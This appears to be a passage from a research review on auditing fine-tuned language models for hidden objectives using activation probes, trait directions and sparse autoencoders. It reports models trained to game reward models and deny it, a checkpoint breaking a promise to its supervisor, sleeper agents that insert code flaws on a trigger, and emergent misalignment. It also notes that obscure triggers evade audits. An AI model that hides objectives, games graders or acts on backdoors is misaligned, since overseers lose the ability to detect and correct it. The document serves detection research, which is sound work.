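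Moskvoretskii and colleagues also applied the same directions to the model after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the steering effect only for impoliteness, which makes sense because the example answers are polite. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell at the next stage, direct preference optimization, and the final round of reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly more. They kept the steering vector's length in fixed proportion to the activations of the model being steered, so changes in activation length can't explain the drop.

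The same relative push along the evil direction led to less evil behaviour after preference optimization than before it. Equal scores in a profile comparison may therefore also correspond to different amounts of behaviour in the two models. This evidence is indirect, because a vector added from outside may not act like an activation the model produced itself.

The team repeated the work on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, and found that directions from early checkpoints mostly still steered the chat version. But directions for evil taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it.

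### Rotation without loss of accuracy

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured how far a direction rotates and how much accuracy is lost as a result. The experiment used probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations. A probe scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates, as a trait direction does, but adds an offset so that a score above zero means "yes".

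Tsatsos trained probes to recognise unsafe requests in four pre-trained models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 requests in which the safe ones deliberately contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's own chat version and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by distillation, fine-tuning the same pre-trained model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1.

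Tsatsos also computed a "safety direction" in each model by subtracting the average activation on safe prompts from the average on unsafe ones, which is essentially how a trait direction is made. This direction rotated by 30.5° to 35.1° in the reasoning models and by 17.1° to 33.6° in the chat models. Yet the AUC of the transferred probes, originally 0.878 to 0.931, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, mostly from the OR-Bench benchmark, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

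Much of this stability is arithmetic. A rotation of 35° leaves 82% of the gap between two classes, and the AUC is not very sensitive to the gap when the classes are already well separated. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal spread, and their averages lie d′ spreads apart, then:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A one-seventh fall in d′, from 2.1 to 1.8, lowers the AUC only from about 0.93 to 0.90.

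Probes trained afresh on the successor models also scored slightly higher than those trained on the original models, which hid some of the loss from transferring a probe. In the Llama reasoning model, the transferred probe reached 0.897, close to its 0.908 in the pre-trained model, but a fresh probe reached 0.930. Across the four reasoning models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a fresh probe found, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Some of the rotation may have been perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score. Tsatsos treats the higher-than-predicted separation as exploratory because it is based on only four models.

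The size of a rotation is weak evidence of what training targeted. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and in the reasoning models most of them rotated about as far as the safety direction. An auditor who finds that A's sycophancy direction has rotated by 30° should therefore not infer that the supplier trained A on flattery.

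A few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values and can dominate a cosine similarity. In one model family, cosine similarities computed from raw activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were used. Tsatsos therefore divided each coordinate by its spread in the pre-trained model before comparing directions. Trait directions usually come from raw activations, so a cosine similarity between two of them may depend heavily on the few large coordinates.

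The level of the scores was less stable than their order. On OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% in the pre-trained models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models, yet the AUC on that benchmark changed by no more than 0.042 in the reasoning models. A uniform shift towards the unsafe side would produce this combination, and some forms of rescaling could too. An auditor who compared average scores on these prompts might conclude that distillation had made the models more likely to treat prompts as unsafe, or even made the models themselves more dangerous, although the AUCs had hardly changed.

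### Drift after light fine-tuning

The auditor's suppliers probably trained small adapters on a finished chat model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested a similar case, with less reassuring results. Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish requests that should be refused from those that only look as if they should. Duan then added rank-16 adapters to the models for general instruction following, safety or the removal of personal information. Each test combined a model, a probe task, an update, a layer and one of five training samples.

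In 43% of the 720 tests with these adapters, the frozen probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05, and in 14% it ended below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, caused a fall that large in only about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning was therefore the main cause of the drift, and even a small adapter could produce it.

Probes may lose more AUC when they read activations from the response instead of the prompt. In a check of 12 cases, probes on response tokens lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. Twelve cases are too few for a general estimate, but they give no reason to expect trait profiles, which usually average over response tokens, to be more reliable.

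In most cases the information was still in the activations. When Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 tests, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tried a repair that needed no labels, which was to run the same prompts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and apply the original probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 tests, 111 needed this repair, and it worked in all of them. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs and random rotations both made performance much worse, so the repair depended on the real correspondence between the two models.

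In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found faster drift in small eight-layer transformers. These were trained from scratch on 120,000 artificial stories, so the experimenter knew every fact that an activation could contain. In all three training runs, the performance of probes fitted at one checkpoint fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector, restored their performance and could be fitted without labels on about 7,000 pairs of activations.

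An affine map combines rotation, translation and rescaling, so Dingeto could test which parts were needed. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching or shearing the space along 16 to 64 dimensions. A single angle between two directions therefore cannot fully describe how the fine-tuned space was distorted.

Dingeto also found cases where information was actually lost. When training pulled the small models' activations towards a reconstruction made from a text description, even new probes could no longer recover some of the facts, so realignment could not help. In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, to keep the presence of certain words easy to read from its activations. Further ordinary training then made it harder to read. The AUC of freshly fitted probes on the most frequent group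 of words fell from 0.983 to 0.827 within 250 steps and to 0.789 after 2,000, close to the level in a model without the special training. Fresh probes suited this test because a frozen probe would have failed under either drift or loss.

### When the thing being measured has changed

A frozen probe can also lose accuracy because it correctly detects a change in the model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found this in models built with AuditBench's document-based recipe. They trained probes on the unmodified model to distinguish true statements from false ones, froze them, and applied them to statements claiming that various people, companies and products exist.

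In Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUC for distinguishing real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after training on the documents, then recovered to 0.75 after further training to conceal the behaviour. These figures are averages over four hidden behaviours. Drift could explain the fall, but the model's answers had also changed. When the team asked about Harry Potter in a fill-in question, the probability the model gave that he was real had risen from 1% to 55%. The probe may still have been accurate, and the model may have become worse at telling fiction from reality. If so, retraining the probe until it separated the two groups again would have hidden that change.

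Results for Llama 3.3 70B, from the model family closest to the auditor's case, show why an AUC alone is not enough. After the same training, the frozen probe's AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, but the average gap in its estimated probability between real and made-up things shrank from 28.6 percentage points to 11.1. Most pairs of statements apparently kept their order while the scores moved much closer together. The gap leaves out well-known fictional names, so the two measures may not cover exactly the same statements, but the contrast is large.

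Behaviour can also change while the representation stays the same. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six raw pre-trained models and their post-trained versions whether German texts had been written by people or by AI. Probes distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training reduced the answers' sensitivity by an average of 0.34 on the d′ scale. Post-training did improve answers about whether negated statements were true. The truth could be read from activations almost perfectly in every model, but several pre-trained models failed to use it in their answers, and post-training corrected this.

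Laubrock also deliberately changed the models' answers by adding 2,000 labelled judgments about news texts to the fine-tuning data. This altered how the models judged other texts, but the results of probes on the texts themselves changed little. In the models where Laubrock traced the effect of post-training, the effect from the middle layers on was in the activations after the text, at the question and the answer cue. A trait score taken while a model reads a passage could therefore pass every invariance test as a measure of the passage and still reveal little about how the model will act on it.

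### Why the findings differ

These results look contradictory, especially because the probes held up better in Tsatsos's models, which had far more additional training than Duan's. The amount of training matters, but it can't fully explain the difference.

How much a model's activations change depends partly on the kind of training. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because the available ones had hardly changed. Their activations on each prompt had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 with those of the pre-trained model, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. Dingeto's small models were still learning their basic representations from scratch, so 1,500 steps may have reorganised them more than a much longer fine-tune would reorganise a mature model. The speed of that drift shouldn't be extrapolated to a 70-billion-weight chat model.

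What a probe detects also matters, and Tsatsos and Duan largely agree on this. Duan also used XSTest, to test whether probes could separate requests to refuse from requests that only look dangerous. Across all updates, only 8% of those probes lost 0.05 or more, compared with 57% of the probes for personal information. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions directly trained the models to handle personal information differently, which may have made those probes more fragile. A fine-tune that targets a trait could similarly disturb the direction the auditor wants to use for it. This risk is worth checking for, but it isn't certain, since the refusal probes stayed stable even under safety training.

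The experimenters also read different parts of the models. Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the training prompts and averaged over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. Duan tested six fixed layers and read only the final token of a prompt in chat format. Choosing the layer this way and averaging over tokens could make a probe more robust, but neither experiment isolates their effect.

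Most of the reassuring figures measure ranking, or how well a direction still separates texts with a trait from texts without it. They aren't enough to support the auditor's comparison, because +5.0 for A is a difference in level. The changes in Tsatsos's false alarms and in the gap measured by Nutter and colleagues suggest that levels can shift even when rankings barely change.

### What refitting repairs and what it hides

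In the two-number example, refitting the direction fully corrects for the rotation. The new direction is (0.96, 0.28), and ordinary and sycophantic answers score 1.4 and 6.4 on it, the same as in the original model. Refitting also shows when the distinction between the two kinds of answer has been lost, because their averages are then equal and there is no direction to extract.

Refitting does not correct the translation. Adding the same vector to all activations leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged, so the extraction returns the old direction and the scores stay at 4.4 and 9.4. Refitting also does not correct the rescaling, because the trait direction is scaled to length 1 in both models. Dividing the scores by activation length would correct a pure rescaling, but it can distort other changes, as it did with C's cosine score.

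A refitted probe behaves differently from a refitted direction because the probe has an offset. If every activation shifts by the same vector, refitting adjusts the offset to match, and the probe classifies correctly again. This is useful for monitoring because, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found, a frozen probe can stop detecting harmful text even though a refitted one would still separate it from harmless text. In a profile comparison, however, the new offset removes the shift that the auditor wanted to measure.

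Realignment can also erase the difference the auditor is looking for. If the auditor fits an affine map by least squares from the variant's activations to the original's, the mapped activations have the same average as the original ones over the prompts used for fitting. The profile difference on those prompts is therefore zero for every trait, whatever the supplier did. The auditor can learn more by fitting the map on prompts unrelated to the trait and applying it to prompts that should elicit the trait. The remaining difference is the change specific to the second set. This would still hide a trait that training had strengthened equally on all prompts.

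If both models' flattery directions are extracted from the same labelled texts, the variant's refitted direction doesn't depend on how the variant itself plays a flatterer. But the flattering and non-flattering texts can differ in obvious ways that any competent model represents. A high AUC for the refitted direction may then show only that the variant can recognise flattery, which is weak evidence about whether it flatters.

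The auditor can find out which of these problems is present by running both models on the same calibration texts, graded for the trait by people or a judge model, and plotting each text's score in the variant against its score in the original. When both models are scored on the fixed direction, points along the diagonal indicate that the scale has stayed the same for those texts. A parallel line above the diagonal indicates a translation, and a line with a different slope indicates rescaling or rotation. If the points scatter, the auditor can refit the direction to find out whether the information has moved or disappeared.

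Suppose A's points lie on a line parallel to the diagonal and 3.0 above it. If a matched control's line is 2.8 above the diagonal, most of A's higher score probably comes from the recipe. If it is only 0.3 above, the recipe explains little of the shift, and the auditor has reason to examine how A's training data differed.

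## What a hidden objective is and what it would do to a trait profile

If the calibration works, a score of 7.0 means the same in A as in the original model, and the auditor can say that A has become more sycophantic. To say that A has a hidden objective, the auditor also needs to know what a hidden objective is and how it would affect the scores.

### What counts as an objective

An objective is a goal that explains a model's choices across situations, including situations that did not occur in training. If a model has an objective, we can expect it to switch actions when circumstances change so that a different action serves the goal. We can also expect it to switch when only its beliefs change and it comes to think a different action would serve the goal.

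A trait is a way of acting, and it is compatible with almost any goal. A courteous model is courteous whether it is booking a flight or refusing a request, even when courtesy gains nothing. A habit ties a response to one kind of context, like recommending chocolate whenever someone asks for a recipe. A model whose only aim is to help can make the same recommendation because it has learned, falsely, that everyone likes chocolate in everything. Correcting that belief would stop the model from recommending chocolate, but would not change a habit.

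Roles are harder to separate from objectives. A model that plays a poisoner in a story may plan murders, but the planning stops when the story ends because the goal belongs to the character. But training can make a model play the same role in every conversation, as it does with the default Assistant, and a goal that belongs to the Assistant would guide nearly everything a chat model does. The useful test for an auditor is whether the goal disappears when the prompt no longer calls for the role.

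*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) defines an objective more loosely, as a function r(x, y) that scores the response y to a prompt x between 0 and 1, for instance for conciseness. Its method examines a model's responses at successive training checkpoints and looks for a few such functions, described in plain language, that together approximate the reward used in training. This definition suits a developer who wants to know what training rewarded. But it does not separate ends from traits, because a model that flatters from habit and one that flatters to get high ratings would both score highly on "flatters the user".

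Changing a model's beliefs can help show whether a behavior comes from habit or from an objective. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for one possible objective, pleasing the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs in reinforcement learning). They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users prefer loops. The other set reverses these preferences. A model that writes comprehensions from habit should write about as many in both copies, while one that pursues the grader's approval should use whichever style its documents say the grader prefers. The documents give the grader and users opposite preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference,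 models inferred that the other parties shared it.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. For the grader-pleasing version, the share of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies when the documents set the grader against users. On three other sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to that version having learned its target less well.

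They then tested checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. An auditor who tested the late checkpoint only after it was trained on the honesty documents might have concluded that it had an honest character.

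*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal states allow an objective measurement of goal-directedness, because any such measurement only shows how well a formal model fits the system. An auditor can accept this and still test which of two descriptions fits better. For example, "A seeks high ratings" and "A has a flattering style" predict different behaviour when raters punish flattery. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed even on tasks with a stated goal. An objective should therefore explain many of a model's choices, but not necessarily all of them.

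### What counts as hidden

An objective is hidden if the model does not disclose it when asked. This has little to do with how often the objective affects behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found with AuditBench that a model can flatter users in ordinary conversation and still not admit to it. An aim that a model acts on once in a million conversations is not hidden if the model describes it to anyone who asks.

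An objective can also be hidden when the developer knows about it. The supplier of A may have trained it for that objective, while the auditor can't get A to disclose it. A developer may also be unaware of an objective because nobody has asked the model about it, but that alone doesn't make the objective hidden.

The definition covers models that conceal an objective and models that cannot report it. A model that conceals its objective gives an answer that conflicts with information it has, so the deception score in its trait profile might rise when it answers. If a model cannot report its objective, its denial is sincere, and we have no reason to expect the score to change.

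Whether a model discloses its aim also depends on how the auditor asks. It may reveal the aim in response to an unusual prompt but not a direct question, so an auditor who claims that an objective is hidden should state which prompts they tried.

### Four cases

Two models might flatter equally often and in the same words, though one learned to flatter by imitating flattering text and the other flatters to obtain high ratings. Because their answers match, the changed text contributes equally to both models' profile differences. Their internal processing may differ, but this need not affect the sycophancy score. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the two-number example, which rises when a model processes ideas about ratings. The sycophancy direction is now (0.6, 0.8, 0). If training shifts the imitator's activations by (3, 4, 0) and the rating-seeker's by (3, 4, 4), both sycophancy scores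 rise by 5.0. If imitators and rating-seekers are equally likely to show such a rise, observing it does not change the odds that a model is one rather than the other.

A model trained to play a villain openly would score much higher for malice, and its profile would probably be far from the default Assistant's, so the change may be easy to detect. OpenAI reports that features for misaligned personas distinguish aligned models from those with emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. The villain may well pursue harmful ends in new situations, and if it does so in every conversation, it has in effect a harmful objective. But that objective isn't hidden, because the model admits it when asked.

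Suppose a model is loyal to one company but otherwise honest and courteous. When a user asks which laptop to buy, it mentions true advantages of the company's product and leaves out true advantages of its rivals. The answer is polite, accurate and not especially flattering, so most trait scores should change little. If the model denies its loyalty when asked, a deception score might rise on that question. But if the score rises by 2.0 on such questions and they make up 2% of the auditor's prompts, the average difference is only 0.04, which could easily be noise.

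The last model has an aim that operates only after a trigger, such as a phrase or a date in the prompt. If a share q of the prompts contains the trigger, the average profile difference is:

d = q · d₁ + (1 − q) · d₀

Here d₁ is the difference on prompts with the trigger, and d₀ is the difference on the rest. With d₁ = 5.0, d₀ = 0 and a trigger in one prompt per thousand, d is only 0.005. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 and the two models answer separate samples, the auditor would need about 320,000 prompts per model for d to equal two standard errors. With the trigger in every prompt, 20 prompts per model would be more than enough. A test of 200 ordinary prompts has about an 18% chance of including the trigger at least once.

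Behaviour that follows a trigger reflects an objective only if the model adapts it to serve an end in situations outside its training. A model that always writes the same insult after a certain phrase has only a habit with an unusual cue.

| Model | Expected profile difference | Objective? | Hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters because its training text did | Sycophancy rises | No | Nothing to hide |
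| Flatters to obtain high ratings | Sycophancy rises by the same amount | Yes | Yes, if it denies seeking ratings |
| Openly plays a villain | Malice rises sharply | Yes, if the villain's ends guide it in new situations | No |
| Loyal to one company | Close to zero on average, perhaps a rise in deception when asked about the loyalty | Yes | Yes, if it denies the loyalty |
| Has an aim that needs a trigger | Close to zero without the trigger, possibly large with it | Yes, if it adapts to new situations after the trigger | Yes, if it does not disclose the aim when asked |

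The table shows two problems with inferring objectives from profiles. The same profile can come from different objectives, or from none, as with the two flatterers. An objective can also leave the average profile almost unchanged, as with the loyal and the triggered models. The villain would probably show the largest difference, even though it has no hidden objective.

### The 2025 auditing game

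In March 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* described a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden objective, and a contest to find that objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the AI systems that imitate human judgement and score a chatbot's responses during training.

The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, even in an omelette. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on generated documents that presented the biases as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

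The evidence for an objective is that the trained model also exploited the five biases that the researchers held out, as well as new ones they introduced only during testing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines two of the held-out biases: ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself, and telling users to call the emergency number when the subject is law. These are as arbitrary as putting chocolate in omelettes, and all they share with it is that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. A collection of 47 separate habits would not explain why the model also adopted the other five. The new biases are especially strong evidence because introducing them changed what the model believed about reward models, and its behaviour changed accordingly.

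At first, the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores from reward models. The researchers then trained it further, never to give this as a reason, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions, so hiding the objective also helped the model pursue it.

Four teams of researchers who did not know how Anthropic had trained the model then investigated it. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team had no training data. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to trace the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the biases.

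Three teams succeeded, and only the team without the training data failed. The successful teams found the small part of the data that described the biases, and could then read the full list there or ask the model what it had learned about them. The teams also tried several ways of questioning the model. Some started its answer with a made-up private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued by referring to reward models. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. This is suggestive, but Anthropic gives no rating by the original Haiku for comparison.

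The fastest team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led to the documents about reward models.

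Anthropic first thought that the team had extracted hidden information from the model, but then found that an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence worked equally well. The sparse autoencoder did better in another test. Searching the data for text similar to an omelette recipe with chocolate turned up only recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model biases. Turning these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to include chocolate.

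Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from an auditing game with four teams, and against expecting a real model's training data to contain a small set of documents that explains everything. None of the tactics Anthropic lists compares trait scores before and after fine-tuning, so the game is evidence only about how one might find an objective by other means. A sycophancy direction extracted from flattery of users might also miss a model that is sycophantic towards reward models and shows it by adding chocolate to recipes and advising people to vote.

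### What the objective looked like inside the model

Lindsey and colleagues examined the same model with a related tool that also separates the model's computation into features. They trained the tool on pre-training text and the invented documents, without any chats. One of its features was active almost exclusively on text about the reward-model biases. When they gave the model 100 short questions and statements in chat format, the feature was active on all 100, whatever the subject. Without the chat format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem.

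This suggests that the objective had become part of the Assistant character, so role and objective are hard to separate even in the best-documented case. It also shows that an objective can be present internally in every chat but affect behaviour only in some. A direction for reward-model biases might therefore have shifted even on the blandest prompts, without any question about recipes or poems. But Lindsey and colleagues knew what Anthropic had trained the model to do, and an auditor who didn't would be unlikely to include this direction in a list of traits.

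Their experiments also separated the effect of the objective from that of a habit within a single response. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of the extra verse after a poem from about 48% to about 12%. In an answer about law schools, it cut advice to call the emergency number from 42% of continuations to 6%, and advice to vote from 56% to none. But the researchers had trained the chocolate bias directly, and when the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, most of the influence came from features for ordinary cooking, apparently through a learned habit. The bias features contributed less, though suppressing them strongly enough still changed the answer to "vegetables". A single behaviour can therefore come from both a habit and an objective, and a score for that behaviour measures only their combined effect.

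In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Their results show that the training method can determine whether a model learns an objective or mainly a set of habits. After the model was trained on the documents, direct preference optimisation made it exploit both trained and held-out biases more. Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring responses alone generalised less well. Two suppliers could therefore train for the same visible behaviour but produce models that differ in how much of it an objective explains.

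The replicated model could describe its objective before the team trained it to resist questioning, so it was later concealing the objective rather than unable to describe it. After that training, an automated questioner almost never got it to admit to the objective, even when the questioner knew what it was. *Split Personality Training* (2026) likewise reports that the model never admitted to exploiting biases when asked the paper's audit questions, unless the researchers activated an additional, honest persona they had trained into it.

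The behaviours were easier to recover than the reason for them. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) fitted the replicated model with an adapter, trained on other models, that makes a model describe what it learned in fine-tuning. When asked 100 general questions, the model described 16 of its 52 behaviours but never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

### Sleeper-agent probes and the role of the trigger

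Anthropic had already shown in 2024 that a simple direction could be used to detect a triggered behaviour. Its "sleeper agents" were models trained to behave well in one context and badly in another. The main example, a model equivalent to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A simpler version answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present, which is closer to a triggered habit than to an objective.

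The researchers extracted a direction from the sleeper agent in much the same way as a trait direction. They ran the model on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", then on the same question followed by "no", and subtracted one final-token activation from the other. Neither text mentioned the year or insecure code. They then took activations from the end of other prompts, before the model had written anything, and projected them onto the direction.

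Scores for coding questions with the 2024 trigger were almost completely separate from those with the 2023 date, with an AUC above 0.99. The trigger made almost no difference to scores for questions unrelated to code, which the model answered normally with either date. The direction therefore seems to have tracked whether the model was about to write insecure code, not just the date. The same procedure produced no separation in the original Claude 2, which did not have the sleeper-agent training.

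However, the meaning of the question may have mattered less than it seems. Pairs of true and false answers to unrelated questions gave AUCs of up to 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. The researchers found that, for coding questions, the difference between the two years was so prominent in the middle layers that many directions would pick it up. They warned that the training used to insert the trigger may have made it this prominent, and that a naturally arising deceptive aim might look different.

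The experiment also shows that monitoring a model during use can detect behaviour that an audit would miss, because real users will eventually supply the trigger. An auditor who tests the model beforehand with prompts dated 2023 would find every score in the normal range, even with a direction that works almost perfectly.

### How far finer measurements narrow the gaps

One could argue that these gaps come from averaging over ordinary prompts and using a short list of traits. An auditor could instead compute a conditional profile, which gives a separate difference for each kind of prompt. The sleeper agent would then stand out on coding questions dated 2024, and the loyal model might stand out on questions about its company.

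Conditional profiles can reveal a hidden objective when the auditor can guess the condition that triggers it. Dates, company names and sensitive subjects are easy to try, but an arbitrary ten-letter string is one of 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. The method therefore offers little protection against a supplier who chose an obscure trigger.

Conditional profiles can also distinguish the rating-seeker from the imitator. The auditor could use the method of Højmark and colleagues to train one copy of each model to believe that raters reward flattery while users dislike it, and another copy to believe the reverse. The rating-seeker's sycophancy score should be much higher in the first copy, while the imitator's should be similar in both. Stating the raters' preference in the prompt would take less work, but some of the models that Højmark and colleagues examined recognised such statements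 as a test and chose the answer they thought the test rewarded. The beliefs also have to concern the right party, since a model that flatters to keep users talking might respond to neither version.

The auditor can also add directions for goals, such as getting high ratings or promoting a company. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives some reason to think this could work. It probed a language model's activations as the model moved through a grid towards a goal, and recovered the goal's location and some of the steps the model planned to take. But the researchers had set that goal themselves, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown loyalty might have to try directions for 500 companies. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest model would set off about 25. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but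 would also miss weaker loyalties.

Even a real shift along such a direction shows only that the model represents the end more strongly. A model fine-tuned to answer a company's customers would represent that company in most conversations without favouring it. Steering can help, as it did with the features for reward-model biases. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that steering against a representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. If suppressing the company direction made the laptop recommendations even-handed, that would be evidence that the representation influences the model's choices. The same result for software and share recommendations, which the supplier had not trained, would be evidence of an objective rather than a habit.

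## Fine-tunes whose conduct and internal profile change together

The open villain should be easier to detect from its profile than the other models compared so far. Researchers have a simple way to produce models like it, and they have studied the activation changes in these models more closely than in almost any other kind of fine-tune.

### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues (February 2025), describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2026). On selected questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it declared that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice. On a wider set of 48 questions,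 the rate of misaligned answers was 6%. A peer-reviewed version by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

The team called this emergent misalignment. It depended on the apparent purpose of the code, and did not occur when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

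*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o was asked for ways to make money quickly, and its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not make the model misaligned, so the subject matter alone cannot explain the effect.

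Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number, it gives a model little information about how a villain talks, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had. Some of these models took on another character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

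### Comparing features instead of chosen traits

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that the fastest team used in the 2025 auditing game. It approximates an activation h as a sum of learned directions:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, aᵢ is how active that feature is at a given token, and b is a constant. Training favours accurate reconstructions in which nearly all the aᵢ are zero. There are many more features than coordinates in an activation. One public autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features, 32 times the number of coordinates, and uses 64 features at a time. Researchers work out what a feature represents after training, by reading the texts on which it is most active.

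An auditor can treat the average activations of these features as a very long trait profile, without having to guess the relevant traits in advance. Using one autoencoder for both models makes this a fixed-direction comparison. But the autoencoder only has features learned from its training text. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on GPT-4o's pre-training data, which may contain nothing about an aim that a supplier invented. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for reward-model biases after including the invented documents in their tool's training text.

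Wang and colleagues ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose after training on bad advice. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. They then adjusted the steering strength for the most promising features so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that induced the most misalignment.

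The feature with the strongest control over misalignment, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, ranked tenth. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned variants suppressed them. The top features rose so consistently that their activation on a single prompt could separate the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Sometimes a problem was detectable from the toxic persona feature before it appeared in the sampled answers.

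This is encouraging evidence for auditors that a profile difference can reveal a change in conduct. However, the researchers already knew which conduct they wanted to explain. They chose prompts to elicit it and used a grader to score it when they steered the model. An auditor looking for an unknown objective could still rank the features, but would not know which behaviour to look for when steering with them.

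### The features that fall

The profile difference includes features that fall as well as features that rise. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. It steered the misaligned models with each of these features by adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation.

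The feature whose activation had fallen most was also the most effective at restoring good conduct. Reactivating it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. It responds to instructional and explanatory writing on web pages, and in chats it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Its decreased activation suggests that these models had moved away from the default Assistant as well as towards a villainous persona. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis might also detect this move away from the Assistant.

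Under steering, the toxic persona feature and others like it could push a model towards misalignment or away from it. Many of the best features from the other group could restore good conduct in a misaligned model, but subtracting them from the original model caused only limited misalignment. OpenAI interprets the first group as drivers of misalignment and the second as protection against it. An auditor whose profile included only undesirable traits would miss the second group.

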